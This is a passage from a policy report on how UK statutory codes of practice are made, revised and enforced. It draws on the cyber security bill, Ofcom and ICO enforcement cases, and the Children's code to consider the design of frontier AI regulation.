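The case is deliberately a close one, where the choice of clause matters most. A company whose method was plainly reckless would lose under any of the six clauses if the regulator found out, while a company with a plainly superior method and good records would win under all of them. But close cases would probably be common in frontier AI, because experts don't yet agree on how to measure many of the dangers, and the company that built a model holds most of the evidence about it. A regulator that had to prove every breach from the outside would often fail for lack of evidence, even when it was right.

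The reversed burden deals with that problem but puts better methods at some disadvantage. A new testing technique has no track record, so a developer may find it hard to prove that it works even if it does. Cautious companies would run the test in the code as well as their own, and spend staff time and computing power on a check they considered obsolete. This drawback is modest if somebody keeps the code up to date, but much harder to defend if the code is years old.

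None of the six clauses can make up for a badly chosen parent duty. If Parliament had written that a developer "shall test every model before internal use", the company would lose under all six, because the code would only repeat an absolute obligation and using a better method would be no defence. A law that enforced the Seoul commitments exactly as they stand would have nearly the opposite result, because each developer writes its own policy. If this company's policy allowed it to predict a model's abilities instead of testing them, it could meet the parent duty by following that policy, and would have a good defence even with the burden of proof reversed.

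## How codes are written and revised, and how long it takes

In Britain, the first code under an Act has tended to take about as long to produce as the Act took to pass, or longer. Revising a code can be quick, but some codes go unrevised for years. This experience only partly supports the usual argument for putting technical detail in a code, which is that a minister or regulator can change it faster than Parliament can change an Act.

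### From first draft to withdrawal

The UK's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, now before Parliament, sets out a typical procedure in three short clauses. Under clause 36 of the bill as introduced in November 2025, the minister "may" write a code, so companies could be bound for years by duties that no code explains. Before preparing or revising a code, the minister must consult "such persons as the Secretary of State considers appropriate". The clause names nobody and sets no minimum consultation period. Judges have filled part of this gap. Since *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about school closures, they have expected public bodies to consult while proposals can still change, give people enough information and time, and consider the replies properly.

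Under clause 37, the minister then lays a draft before Parliament under the negative procedure, with the usual 40 days for objections. According to TheyWorkForYou, the minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs that he could issue the code if Parliament approved the draft, but the clause requires only that Parliament not vote against it.

The 40 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or between sessions, and any break of more than four days that both Houses take, so the wait is often about two months. Under a similar rule, ministers laid the 2022 changes to the Highway Code on 1 December 2021 and brought them into force on 29 January 2022. A draft laid just before the summer break would wait until well into autumn.

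A cyber code would take effect on the day it was published unless it specified another date. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, thought this could be too abrupt. He quoted David Cook of the law firm DLA Piper, who had told the committee that adapting to a new law often requires a "multi-year programme of reform" from businesses. Narayan said he expected regulators to make sure companies could adapt at a proportionate pace, but he did not offer to write a lead-in period into the bill. A minister could still include one in the code, because clause 36 allows transitional provisions. The telecoms security code gives the largest providers until March 2024 for the simplest measures and March 2028 for the hardest.

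Every revision goes through consultation and the 40 days again, however small or urgent it is. Nothing obliges the minister to revise an outdated code. The nearest thing to a deadline is clause 40, which requires a report on the legislation, including how ministers have used their powers, at least every five years. Some peers thought that was too long, and UK Parliament's September list of amendments includes proposals for three years and for two. In October the Lords defeated the government in a vote calling for regular reviews of whether the legislation was fit for purpose (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*).

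Withdrawing a code is easier than making one. Under clause 39, the minister consults, then lays a notice before Parliament. The withdrawal takes effect after 40 days, or on another date set in the notice, and neither House can stop it, whereas a vote in the Lords could block a new code. This would matter for frontier AI, where companies or their home governments might press a minister to drop a code that had started to cost the companies money. The parent duty would survive, but companies and courts would have to work out its meaning without the code.

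### How other procedures differ

Most British codes follow the same basic pattern, with differences in who writes them and how easily the author can make small changes.

| | Cyber bill | Highway Code | Children's code | Online safety codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts | Minister | Minister | Information Commissioner | Ofcom |
| Whom they must consult | Anyone the minister considers appropriate | Representative organisations that the minister chooses | The minister and others the Commissioner considers appropriate, such as children, parents and child development experts | A long statutory list, including companies, users, victims of crime and technical experts |
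| What Parliament can do | Either House can reject the draft within 40 days | The same | The same | The same, but both Houses generally have to approve a draft that a minister has ordered Ofcom to change |
| When the code takes effect | On publication, or on a date in the code | On a date the minister sets | 21 days after the Commissioner issues it | 21 days after Ofcom issues it |
| Small changes | Full procedure | No consultation or laying if a change in the law makes the revision necessary | Full procedure | Ofcom can make them alone if the minister agrees |

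A regulator that writes its own code has some independence from ministers, but it still has to submit the draft to one. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the minister can direct Ofcom to change a draft for exceptional reasons of national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government. If Parliament copied that list for frontier AI, foreign relations would probably come up often, because most of the leading developers are American.

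Ministers can also delay a code without changing its text. The Information Commissioner sent the finished Children's code to the government in November 2019, and the government laid it before Parliament in June 2020. A general election and a compulsory notification to the European Commission explain part of the seven-month gap.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission had a similar wait with its code on how shops, hospitals and other services should treat people under the Equality Act 2010. The existing code had been in force since April 2011, but a Supreme Court ruling on the meaning of "sex" in the Act had made it wrong on an important point. The Commission submitted a new draft in September 2025. The draft appears in UK Parliament's *5th Report* (2026), which a Lords scrutiny committee published nine months later, on 18 June 2026.

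The old equality code was revoked by order, which is a more formal way to withdraw a code than the one in clause 39. The order went before the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, the Lords committee that examines ministers' regulations and orders, which lists it in its *10th Report* (2026).

### The 2025 changes to data protection codes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds two steps to the making of data protection codes. First, the Commissioner must publish a draft and set up a panel of subject experts and people the code is likely to affect, or their representatives, to examine it. If the Commissioner rejects the panel's recommendations, it must publish its reasons. Ministers can waive or alter the panel requirement for some codes by regulation. Second, the Commissioner must publish an assessment of whom the code would affect and how.

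These steps address a weakness in the older procedure, under which a regulator had to consult but could largely decide for itself how to answer the replies. A named panel with a published report is harder to ignore, and it gives members of Parliament an independent opinion to read during the 40 days. It will also lengthen an already slow process. For a frontier AI code, choosing the panel is also difficult, since many of the people who understand the tests best work for the companies or recently did.

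The same Act moved some of the Children's code into statute. Services that children are likely to use must now take account of "children's higher protection matters" when they design how they handle personal data. These matters are how best to protect and support children using the service, that children may know less about the risks and their rights, and that children have different needs at different ages. The code already had similar standards on putting the child's best interests first and adapting to the ages of users.

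Parliament put the general principles into law and left the detailed settings in the code. A service that leaves location tracking on by default still departs only from the code, but the Commissioner can now judge that choice against a legal duty more specific than fairness or necessity. The change came almost four years after services first had to conform to the code, when regulators and companies had some experience of applying it. Parliament could follow the same order for AI, waiting to see whether a requirement in a code, such as testing before internal use, worked before putting it in an Act. The drawback is that the requirement would have less legal force until then.

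### How long codes have taken

The table compares how long each code took with how long its Act spent in Parliament, from the bill's introduction to Royal Assent. Months are rounded.

| Code | Passage of the Act | From Act to code in force | From force to first revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's code | 8 months (September 2017 to May 2018) | 27 months (2 September 2020); services had until 2 September 2021, 39 months after the Act, to conform | None by June 2025, after 58 months |
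| Telecoms security code | 12 months (November 2020 to November 2021) | 12 months (1 December 2022) | Consultation on an update began in mid-2025, after about 32 months |
| Online safety codes on illegal content | 19 months (March 2022 to October 2023) | 17 months (17 March 2025) | Draft amendments before Parliament by July 2026, after about 15 months |
| Online safety codes on protecting children | The same Act | 21 months (25 July 2025) | Draft amendments before Parliament by July 2026, after about 11 months |
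| Highway Code, 2022 revision | The power dates from 1988 | 18 months from the start of consultation (July 2020 to 29 January 2022) | 2 months for a change on mobile phones, 5 months for one on self-driving vehicles |

Only one of the four first codes took less time to complete than its Act had spent in Parliament, and the difference was two months. The time from the bill's introduction to the first code coming into force was two years for telecoms and three years for both the Children's code and the online safety codes on illegal content. At that pace, a frontier AI bill introduced in January 2027 would have its first code in force between early 2029 and early 2030.

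Parliament accounted for little of the time it took to produce Ofcom's illegal content codes. Ofcom began consulting on them two weeks after the Online Safety Act passed, having prepared much of the material in advance. The consultation ran until February 2024, and Ofcom then spent almost ten months on the replies and the final text. The process took 73 weeks from Act to code, and the draft was before Parliament for ten of them. Ofcom spent most of the rest deciding what to recommend and defending it against companies with strong legal teams. Detailed regulations would have needed much the same work.

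The comparison is also somewhat unfair to codes because it leaves out the years governments spend preparing a bill. The government published its first full proposals for online safety in April 2019, four and a half years before the Act. Martin says the cyber bill has been in development for more than five years.

Bills also spend long periods waiting to be debated. UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that a Commons committee finished with it on 24 February 2026 and the full House next debated it on 16 June, 16 weeks later. One session of Parliament ended and another began in between. A code doesn't have to compete for debating time in this way, which is probably its biggest practical advantage over an Act.

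A code is no quicker to bring into force than regulations. By convention, government departments leave at least 21 days between laying regulations under the negative procedure and bringing them into force, according to Local Government Lawyer. A draft code has to wait 40 days. Ministers laid telecoms security regulations and the draft code together in September 2022. The regulations came into force on 1 October and the code on 1 December. The gap would probably be smaller under the cyber bill, because regulations that put new duties on companies would need consultation and a vote in both Houses.

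The government's argument about speed also concerns regulations. In November 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sent a Lords committee its *Memorandum from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*. It explains that ministers lost their power to update the 2018 cyber security regulations when Parliament repealed the Act that had given effect to EU law, so they could not extend the rules to new kinds of supplier without another Act. The department points to two attacks on suppliers in 2024. One led the NHS to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures, and the other exposed the records of 27,000 military personnel, reservists and veterans. The department argues that relying on new Acts to deal with such threats is so impractical that it "could be considered dangerous".

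Although the attacks don't prove that updated rules would have kept the hackers out, they illustrate the danger of fixing technical rules in a form that ministers cannot change. Regulations would avoid that danger as well as a code would, provided the Act contained a power to amend them. The main difference is that a code can describe good practice in ordinary language, with examples, and leave room for a better method, whereas regulations have to state a rule that a court can enforce word for word.

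The record on revision is uneven. Ministers changed the Highway Code twice within six months of the January 2022 revision. The first change brought the rule on mobile phones into line with new regulations and could skip the parliamentary stage. The second added advice for people travelling in self-driving vehicles. It took 14 months, including a consultation held a year earlier, but was still finished before any vehicle in Britain had been approved as self-driving.

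Ofcom has also been fairly quick to propose changes. In June 2025, three months after its first codes took effect, it began consulting on further measures, including some on live streaming and the automatic detection of illegal material. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *7th Report* (2026), published on 2 July 2026, drew draft amendments to both sets of user-to-user codes to the special attention of the Lords.

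The Children's code has a much worse record of revision. It did not change between its introduction and the 2025 Act, although in that time TikTok became one of the main services children used and chatbots became common. The Information Commissioner's Office put the code under review after the Act changed the law that the code explained. The procedure allowed an earlier revision, so the delay must have come from the regulator's priorities or resources.

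A power to revise a code is therefore of little use unless somebody has the staff and the obligation to use it. Keeping a code up to date would be hard for frontier AI, because a leading developer can release several generations of model in fifteen months, roughly the time Ofcom needed to get its first amendments to Parliament. A fixed review date would help, as would a shortcut for minor changes like the one Ofcom has. The cyber bill provides neither for its code.

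### Letting industry write the first draft

Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, trade associations draft codes for their parts of the industry and consult the public on them. The aim is to save the regulator's time and use the companies' knowledge. The eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers a code only if it provides "appropriate community safeguards". If a draft falls short, the Commissioner can write a binding industry standard instead.

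The associations submitted eight codes on the worst kinds of material, including child sexual abuse and terrorism, in November 2022. The Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent them back for improvement in February 2023. In June she registered five, covering social media, app stores, hosting, internet providers and equipment. She rejected two, one for messaging, email and similar services and the other for a mixed group that included file storage. Her main complaint was that the drafts did not commit enough services to looking for known child abuse material.

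She held back the eighth, on search engines, because Google and Microsoft had begun adding generative AI to their search products after the associations wrote it. The revised draft covered AI-generated material, and she registered it in September, about three months later. That is much faster than any similarly substantial British revision. It probably helped that the companies were redrafting a text that had not yet taken effect and knew what she could do if they refused.

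The first five codes took effect in December 2023, 29 months after the Act passed. The standards that replaced the two rejected drafts took effect in December 2024. They cover some generative AI services and sites that distribute AI models. Australia therefore had binding rules on part of the AI industry through this route while Britain was still discussing a bill.

Australia had industry draft its first codes, but they still took slightly longer than Britain's Children's code, and the companies that offered the weakest drafts gained an extra year before any code or standard bound them. In the second round, industry drafted nine codes on pornography and other material unsuitable for children, and the Commissioner had registered all of them by September 2025 without having to impose a standard. The companies may have learned that she would impose one if their drafts were too weak, although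 the subject may also have been easier to agree on.

The Australian model would partly suit frontier AI, because the developers that signed the Seoul commitments have already written safety frameworks, and a regulator could ask them to turn the common parts into a draft code. But the regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a weak draft, and the power and staff to write a standard itself. Unless the companies believed it would do so, they would in effect be setting their own rules, as they do now.

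### The objection that codes escape scrutiny

Votes to reject a draft under the negative procedure hardly ever succeed. The Commons last annulled a set of regulations this way in 1979, and the Lords in 2000. In practice, scrutiny consists of a Lords committee reading the draft and pointing out problems, as it did with the equality and online safety drafts in the summer of 2026. Ministers may well change a draft beforehand to avoid a bad report, but they do not have to act on one.

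Clause 37(7) of the cyber bill, as introduced, would have allowed ministers to weaken even this check by making regulations that change the procedure for issuing a code, including the duty to consult in clause 36 and the 40-day period in clause 37. Lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulations a Henry VIII power. Local Government Lawyer's *Peers criticise growing use of ‘Henry VIII’ powers by successive governments* describes a report in which the Lords Constitution Committee accepted that Parliament has to leave details to ministers but objected to broad powers that also let them settle policy.

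The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology defended clause 37(7) by arguing that a rigid procedure could make the code less useful. Its first example was a 40-day period that had become "unfeasible" and was harming the quality of the code, which suggests the department had a shorter period in mind. Its second was a new duty to consult particular people. When Narayan defended the clause in committee three months later, he said ministers might want to add consultation requirements or extend the 40 days. The clause would allow all of these changes, and would also allow the 40-day period to be abolished.

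The department's main safeguard is that both Houses would have to vote for any such change. This is a stronger control than Parliament has over the code itself. But members would vote only once, on a text they could not amend, and every later code would go through the looser procedure. In justifying the safeguard, the department also cites Parliament's ability to scrutinise "the report", in almost the same words it uses to defend a different power, over the contents of the five-yearly report. The passage doesn't address codes, and the drafters seem to have copied it across.

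Oddly, clause 42 of the bill would require a minister to consult before changing what goes into the five-yearly report, but not before using clause 37(7) to remove the duty to consult on a code.

The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, discussed the clause in its *7th Report* (2026), published on 21 July. In response to the Lords committee's recommendation, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments to delete clause 37(7) and the similar power over the five-yearly report. UK Parliament's amendment list describes both as "probing", meaning that they are used to make ministers explain themselves. He also proposed requiring an open public consultation of at least eight weeks before the minister issues or revises any code. The minister could shorten the consultation in an emergency by publishing reasons,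 and would have to respond to the replies before the code took effect.

The clause is not final yet, because the bill is still before Parliament. The two government defeats that Martin reported in October were over regular reviews and a register of hostile foreign powers, not how codes are made.

The committee's side has the better argument. An emergency exception like the one Lord Clement-Jones proposed would address the government's reasonable worry about rigidity without giving ministers control over the whole procedure. The wider objection to codes is weaker, at least as an argument for regulations, because Parliament has no more control over regulations made under the negative procedure than over codes. The objection is stronger when the alternative is an Act, which members can amend line by line.

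The codes on police powers under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which cover stop and search, detention and questioning, offer a precedent for a compromise. Both Houses must approve a new code before it takes effect, but ministers can revise a code by laying the changes before Parliament without a vote. A frontier AI code made the same way would need Parliament's approval at the start, when the important choices are open, and its drafters could then update the tests as the models changed.

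## How regulators enforce duties through codes

To fine a company, a regulator has to prove that the company breached the parent duty, however the code was made. The code still influences almost every stage of the case, and it can matter most before anyone alleges a breach.

### One case from first check to fine

The ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026) records in unusual detail how a regulator enforces duties through a code. MediaLab, a Californian company with no office or staff in Britain, owns the image-sharing site Imgur. On 4 February 2026 the Information Commissioner, John Edwards, fined the company £247,590 for misusing children's data.

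The Imgur case began in May 2021, a few months before services had to conform to the Children's code, when ICO staff looked for services that seemed likely to fall short of it. They identified social media and messaging as a high-risk sector, and Imgur interested them because it ranked eleventh among the websites and apps that British children used to watch videos. The code served as a screening test at this stage, because an outsider can easily see whether a site asks its users' ages but not whether it has a lawful basis for using their data.

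The Commissioner then requested information. In August 2024 he wrote to MediaLab about Imgur's lack of age checks, citing two of the code's standards alongside the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. In October he asked for the company's data protection impact assessment, a written study of risks that the law requires before any high-risk use of personal data. MediaLab replied that it did not record users' ages and thought an assessment unnecessary. ICO staff compared its answers with the code, reasoning that a company that did not follow the code would probably struggle to show that it obeyed the law. The Commissioner opened an investigation on 17 December.

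An investigation can include a compulsory audit, but the ICO conducted this one mainly by letter. Its staff also tested Imgur and found sexual and violent images, and potentially harmful content appeared even with the "mature content" setting off. MediaLab said it had removed no underage accounts in the previous year. The code served as a benchmark because it explains that a service children are likely to use needs an impact assessment even if it is not aimed at them, and it sets out seven steps for doing one.

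On 10 September 2025 the Commissioner sent a notice of intent proposing a fine of £393,000. His findings had to rest on the UK GDPR. He provisionally found that MediaLab had used the data of children under 13 without parental consent or any other lawful basis, and had done no impact assessment. The company blocked British users on 30 September and sent its formal reply a month later. It accepted the main findings and promised that before any return to Britain it would carry out an impact assessment informed by the code, and either limit the site to adults or obtain parents' consent for younger children. The code had become a basis for negotiation because it gave the company specific measures to promise.

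MediaLab's final fine was 37% lower than the proposed one. According to the ICO's *Imgur owner MediaLab fined over children's privacy failures* (2026), the Commissioner considered the company's acceptance of the findings and its promises when setting the fine. He also used the code as evidence of negligence, because MediaLab had put no specific safeguards in place for children even after he warned it about the code and the law in August 2024. A company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which section 127 also requires to take relevant parts of the code into account.

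The Commissioner would probably have reached the same findings without the code. The UK GDPR itself requires a parent's consent when a service relies on consent to use the data of a child under 13. The duty to do an impact assessment came from a list of high-risk activities that the ICO publishes separately. The code's main contribution was to bring Imgur to the ICO's attention.

### The TikTok and Reddit fines

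The ICO has imposed two much larger fines over children's data, one of them for conduct that ended before the code existed in law.

| | TikTok | MediaLab (Imgur) | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | £12.7 million, April 2023 | £247,590, February 2026 | £14,472,500, February 2026 |
| Duties breached | Lawful, fair and transparent use of data; parental consent for under-13s; clear privacy information | Lawful use of data; parental consent for under-13s; impact assessment | The same as MediaLab |
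| Period | May 2018 to July 2020 | September 2021 to September 2025 | No age checks from May 2018 to July 2025; no impact assessment on children before January 2025 |
| From start of period to fine | 58 months | 52 months | 93 months |
| From end of period to fine | 32 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Use of the code | None possible; it was not yet in force | Choosing the company, explaining the impact assessment duty, showing negligence and seriousness | Choosing the company, explaining the impact assessment duty |

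TikTok required users to give a date of birth, but children under 13 got past the check by entering a false one. According to the Upper Tribunal's *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026), TikTok was fined for conduct up to 28 July 2020. That was five weeks before the Children's code came into force and 13 months before services had to conform to it, so the code could not count against TikTok. The case shows that the statutory duties behind the code could support a large fine without it.

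TikTok's appeal has so far concerned a procedural point. The Commissioner needs a court's permission before fining anyone over the use of data for journalism, art, literature or academic work. TikTok argued that it had used the data for artistic purposes, so the fine was invalid without that permission. The First-tier Tribunal rejected the argument in June 2025, and the Upper Tribunal did the same after a hearing in May 2026. Helping to distribute videos that may be art did not make TikTok's use of children's data artistic. The Upper Tribunal sent the rest of the case back to the First-tier Tribunal, which had yet to decide whether TikTok broke the law or whether £12.7 million was the right sum. The Upper Tribunal called the delay "unfortunate" and advised tribunals to be cautious about splitting cases like this. The Commissioner cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending, so TikTok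 has not had to pay for more than three years.

Reddit's case and Imgur's both grew out of the same 2021 check against the code, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026) records that the site had no age checks until July 2025. The law firm Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* dates the start of that period to May 2018. The ICO estimated that about 226,000 children under 13 used Reddit in 2024, a figure cited in Burges Salmon's *ICO’s age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine*.

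Unlike MediaLab, Reddit contested the findings. It argued that it had a legitimate interest in using the data and needed it to perform its contract with users. The ICO replied that the law gives children's interests particular protection, and that a site that bars under-13s has not offered them a contract they could accept. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the ICO cited the code alongside the UK GDPR and other guidance when it found that Reddit should have done an impact assessment.

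The exact fine in the table comes from the ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026). The ICO reduced it from £17.6 million after reading Reddit's representations, according to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026). Reddit had appealed by 1 April 2026. Its case could become an early test of how much weight a tribunal gives the Children's code, if the judges reach that question more quickly than they have in TikTok's case.

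### Ofcom's fines and who pays them

Ofcom has fined more companies than the ICO has over children's data, and in less time, but it has collected very little. The first duties under the Online Safety Act took effect in March 2025. By that October, SCL's *Ofcom issues update on Online Safety Act investigations* (2025) counted 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps. The number of sites was 94 in March 2026, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2026), and by August Ofcom had investigated more than 100 platforms.

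The best figures on payment come from *Online Safety Act*, a letter that Ofcom's group director for online safety, Oliver Griffiths (2026), wrote to a House of Lords committee, dated 6 October. Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount fined. *Adult sites brazenly 'ignore' Ofcom fines*, an earlier report by Hoddinott and Storey for the radio station LBC, found that Ofcom had received £55,000 out of more than £3 million, so the proportion paid has hardly changed as the total fined has grown.

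Most of the companies are foreign or do not disclose where they are. Ofcom fined nine such companies a total of £6.1 million between April 2025 and June 2026, according to its *Freedom of Information request* (2026). If a company has assets in Britain, Ofcom can get a court judgment and send bailiffs. Otherwise, as Griffiths explains, it has to find people and property abroad and hope that a foreign court will recognise the British judgment. Some companies have deliberately registered in places that require them to disclose very little.

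Others refuse openly. The American message board 4chan sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025, arguing that British rules on its users' speech have no force in the US. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports fines on 4chan totalling £540,000 for an inadequate risk assessment, missing protections in its terms of service and a lack of effective age checks. 4chan also faced further penalties of up to £800 a day until it complied.

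Ofcom's strongest power against such a site is to seek a court order for "business disruption measures", which can require payment firms and advertisers to stop dealing with it or internet providers to block it. But Ofcom can seek an order only while the site is breaking its duties. If a site blocks British users and ignores its fine, Ofcom can no longer seek an order, and nothing stops the site from removing the block later. Griffiths suggested that Parliament could allow orders for unpaid fines alone, and pre-emptive orders against sites that could easily return.

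An unpaid fine may still change what a company does. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information, and the site introduced checks. For a regulator concerned with children's safety, the checks matter more than the money. But an unpaid fine deters other companies less, because they may conclude that they can put off age checks until Ofcom investigates and then not pay the fine.

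The Online Safety Act itself requires services to assess risks, to answer Ofcom's demands for information and, where they allow pornography, to use "highly effective" age checks. Ofcom could prove most of the breaches described here from the Act without relying much on its codes. These cases are therefore better evidence of the value of plain duties in an Act than of the value of codes.

Larger companies will be a better test of whether Ofcom's fines get paid. Its early fines fell mainly on small, risky services, but in September it opened an investigation into Aylo, which runs Pornhub (Ofcom, 2026). Griffiths expects bigger firms to be more likely to pay because they usually have British assets. The largest AI developers would probably be more likely to pay too, since several have offices and many paying customers in Britain.

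But a large company can also leave the country. MediaLab blocked Imgur in Britain instead of adding age checks, so adults lost the site along with children. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, has a similar worry about access to AI models. The Imgur case only partly supports him. MediaLab cited cost when it gave up on age checks, but it may also have had other reasons to leave, including new duties under the Online Safety Act. Leaving did not end the ICO's investigation. In *Statement update on Imgur investigation* (2025), an ICO director said that a company could not escape responsibility for earlier breaches by leaving.

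### When a company uses its own measures

Most of the companies that Ofcom has fined had done too little, so in their cases Ofcom did not have to decide whether a serious alternative to a code's measure was good enough. The Online Safety Act makes clear how a case about such an alternative would proceed.

Suppose a code recommends that a file-sharing service compare uploads with a database of known child abuse images, and the service uses its own image classifier instead. The service loses the safe harbour, so Ofcom would first ask for its written record of the alternative. A missing record would be an easy breach to prove. If the service has kept one, Ofcom has to find out whether the classifier works, and it can demand test results or appoint an outside expert to report at the company's expense.

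Ofcom would then have to explain in a provisional notice why the classifier did not meet the parent duty, and consider the company's reply. If it confirmed the breach, it could fine the company and order it to take specific steps. It might well order something close to the code's measure, because it has already consulted on that measure and can defend it in court.

MediaLab argued that its human moderators, reporting tools and "mature content" setting should reduce its fine. The ICO disagreed because MediaLab had not designed these measures to protect under-13s, and ICO staff had found harmful images despite them. In Reddit's case, Addleshaw Goddard reports, the ICO made the more general point that moderation mostly happens after content appears, so children may see it before anyone takes it down.

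In both cases the company had to offer more than good intentions, and the regulator could check the results with an ordinary web browser. An AI developer's substitute for a dangerous-capability test would be much harder to check, because the regulator would need access to the model, and probably to the developer's earlier versions and test data.

### Slow cases and informal pressure

Critics argue that codes mean little because regulators enforce them so slowly, and the ICO's record supports them. Its staff noticed Imgur in 2021, but the Commissioner first wrote to MediaLab in August 2024 and fined it 17 months later. The children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation called the fine "long-overdue" in *UK Information Commissioner issues first financial penalty under the Children’s Code*. Although the fine was under the UK GDPR, the complaint is fair, because services had been expected to conform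 to the code for more than four years by then.

Ofcom has faced similar criticism from campaigners and lawmakers, who were unhappy with its pace, according to *Will platforms see UK online safety enforcement step up a gear* (Hersey, 2026). Ofcom regulates more than 100,000 companies, according to its *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance* (2026), so its investigations in the first 18 months reached roughly one platform for every thousand companies. No plausible increase in staff would let it investigate most of these companies.

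The ICO's resources are stretched differently, because it regulates data use across the whole economy, including government. Since 2022 the Treasury has let it keep up to £7.5 million a year from fines to cover some agreed costs. That may help to fund long cases, but only after companies have paid their fines. It is hard to tell whether the three-year gap before the first letter to MediaLab came from a lack of staff or from other priorities.

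Codes are not the main cause of the delay. TikTok's case involved no code and has lasted the longest of the three. A regulator enforcing detailed regulations would also have to gather evidence, hear the company's side and defend its decision on appeal. However, simple duties can be faster to enforce. DLA Piper's *Online Safety Act* (2025) describes a £20,000 fine, plus £100 a day, on a provider that ignored demands for information. Ofcom imposed it within seven months of the first duties taking effect, since it needed to prove little more than that the company had not replied. A frontier AI law could put a few simple duties in the Act, such as answering the regulator and reporting serious incidents, and leave the harder technical questions to a code.

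Regulators reply that most of their influence comes from supervision, in which they question companies and press them to change before opening a formal case. In August 2026 Ofcom compared its investigations to court cases and argued that a different approach can sometimes prevent harm sooner. The trade publication GRC Report lists warning letters, information requests and audits among Ofcom's tools, and says Ofcom is monitoring commitments from X, Snap, Meta and Roblox. In October Ofcom received the first of X's quarterly reports on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users report (Ofcom, 2026). SCL reported that some file-sharing services have begun to detect child abuse images automatically under an Ofcom enforcement programme.

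The ICO works similarly. In March 2026 it wrote to platforms including Snapchat, Instagram, YouTube and X, asking them to show that their age checks met its expectations. A code helps here because both sides can point to the same written measure. Without one, each company could ask the regulator to explain what "fair" or "proportionate" means for its service.

These examples show that supervision can work, but not how often it does. Many come from the regulators themselves, and the effects of different pressures are hard to separate. For example, Reddit introduced age checks in July 2025, the same month that the ICO sent its provisional findings and Ofcom's children's codes took effect. Even then, the ICO told Reddit that asking new users to declare their own age was too easy to get round. Supervision is also less visible than a fine, so outsiders cannot easily tell a demanding agreement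 from a weak one.

The two approaches depend on each other, because a large company has less reason to respond to a warning letter if it thinks a fine is unlikely or many years away. The possible fines are large enough to get attention. The ICO's limit is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and Ofcom's is £18 million or 10%. But the regulators have yet to show that they can make a large, unwilling company pay within a reasonable time.

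### Information and expertise

Regulators needed legal powers to demand information in all these cases, but those powers were not enough. MediaLab gave the ICO one figure for its British users, then said it was wrong and supplied another, and could not break either down by age. The Commissioner relied on neither figure. His staff instead combined Ofcom's surveys of children's media use with official population statistics, and estimated that between 46,000 and 96,000 children under 13 had used Imgur each year from 2021 to 2023. This required statistical skills and an independent source of data.

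The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since given the ICO powers to require people to attend interviews and to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. Ofcom already had similar powers under the Online Safety Act, and can fine companies that do not reply to its requests. Ofcom has also needed financial information with little connection to online safety, such as large companies' worldwide revenue, which sets the limit on their fines. When companies hide their location, it needs help from foreign police and private investigators. Business disruption orders have to go through a court, so Griffiths suggested that Parliament might also let Ofcom order urgent temporary action itself.

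A regulator for frontier AI would need more technical knowledge than either of them and would have less outside evidence. No public survey could show how a model behaves while only its developer is using it. The regulator would need to be able to test the model or inspect the developer's results, and it would need staff who could recognise a badly designed test. Britain's AI Security Institute has such staff but relies on developers' goodwill for access.

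## Whether online services followed the Age Appropriate Design Code

The ICO has brought cases against TikTok, Reddit and Imgur, but the Children's code covers a vast number of services. Most will never be investigated, so the code's value depends largely on what they do unprompted. Many large platforms have changed their settings for children since 2021, probably in part because of the code. Researchers have not established how much the code contributed, or whether the changes have reduced harm to children.

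### What the code covers

The code applies to online services that people under 18 in the UK are likely to use, even if the company is abroad or aims the service at adults. *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, official advice for businesses updated in August 2026, lists apps, online games, connected toys, search engines, news services and streaming services among those covered.

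The code has 15 standards. Under one, a child's account should start with high privacy unless the service has a compelling reason to do otherwise, so strangers should not be able to see a new user's posts. Under another, profiling, which means using a child's past behaviour to choose what to show next, should be off by default, with a similar exception. Under a third, services should not nudge children into giving up privacy, for instance by putting a large bright "yes" button beside a small grey "no". Services should also either establish their users' ages with a confidence that suits the risks, or give everyone the protections meant for children.

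Following the code can mean several things. A photo-sharing company might rewrite its privacy policy to promise that it hides children's locations. It might also switch off location sharing in every account registered to someone under 18. But that would change nothing for a 12-year-old who signed up with an adult's date of birth. Even if the new setting did apply to her, it would reduce harm only if somebody might otherwise have used her location to find her. Each of these results is harder to observe than the one before, and most studies examine nothing beyond the change of setting.

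### The rush of changes in 2021

The best evidence that the code had an effect is the timing of companies' announcements. Services had until 2 September 2021 to conform. In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap for changes to children's privacy or safety made between 2017 and early 2024. He found 128, and 42 of them came in 2021, more than in any other year.

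Almost half of the 128 changes altered a default setting or built in a permanent protection. The companies made 12 such changes before 2021 and 25 during 2021, 21 of them in the summer or early autumn. In July, for example, Instagram began making new accounts private by default for under-16s, and for under-18s in some countries.

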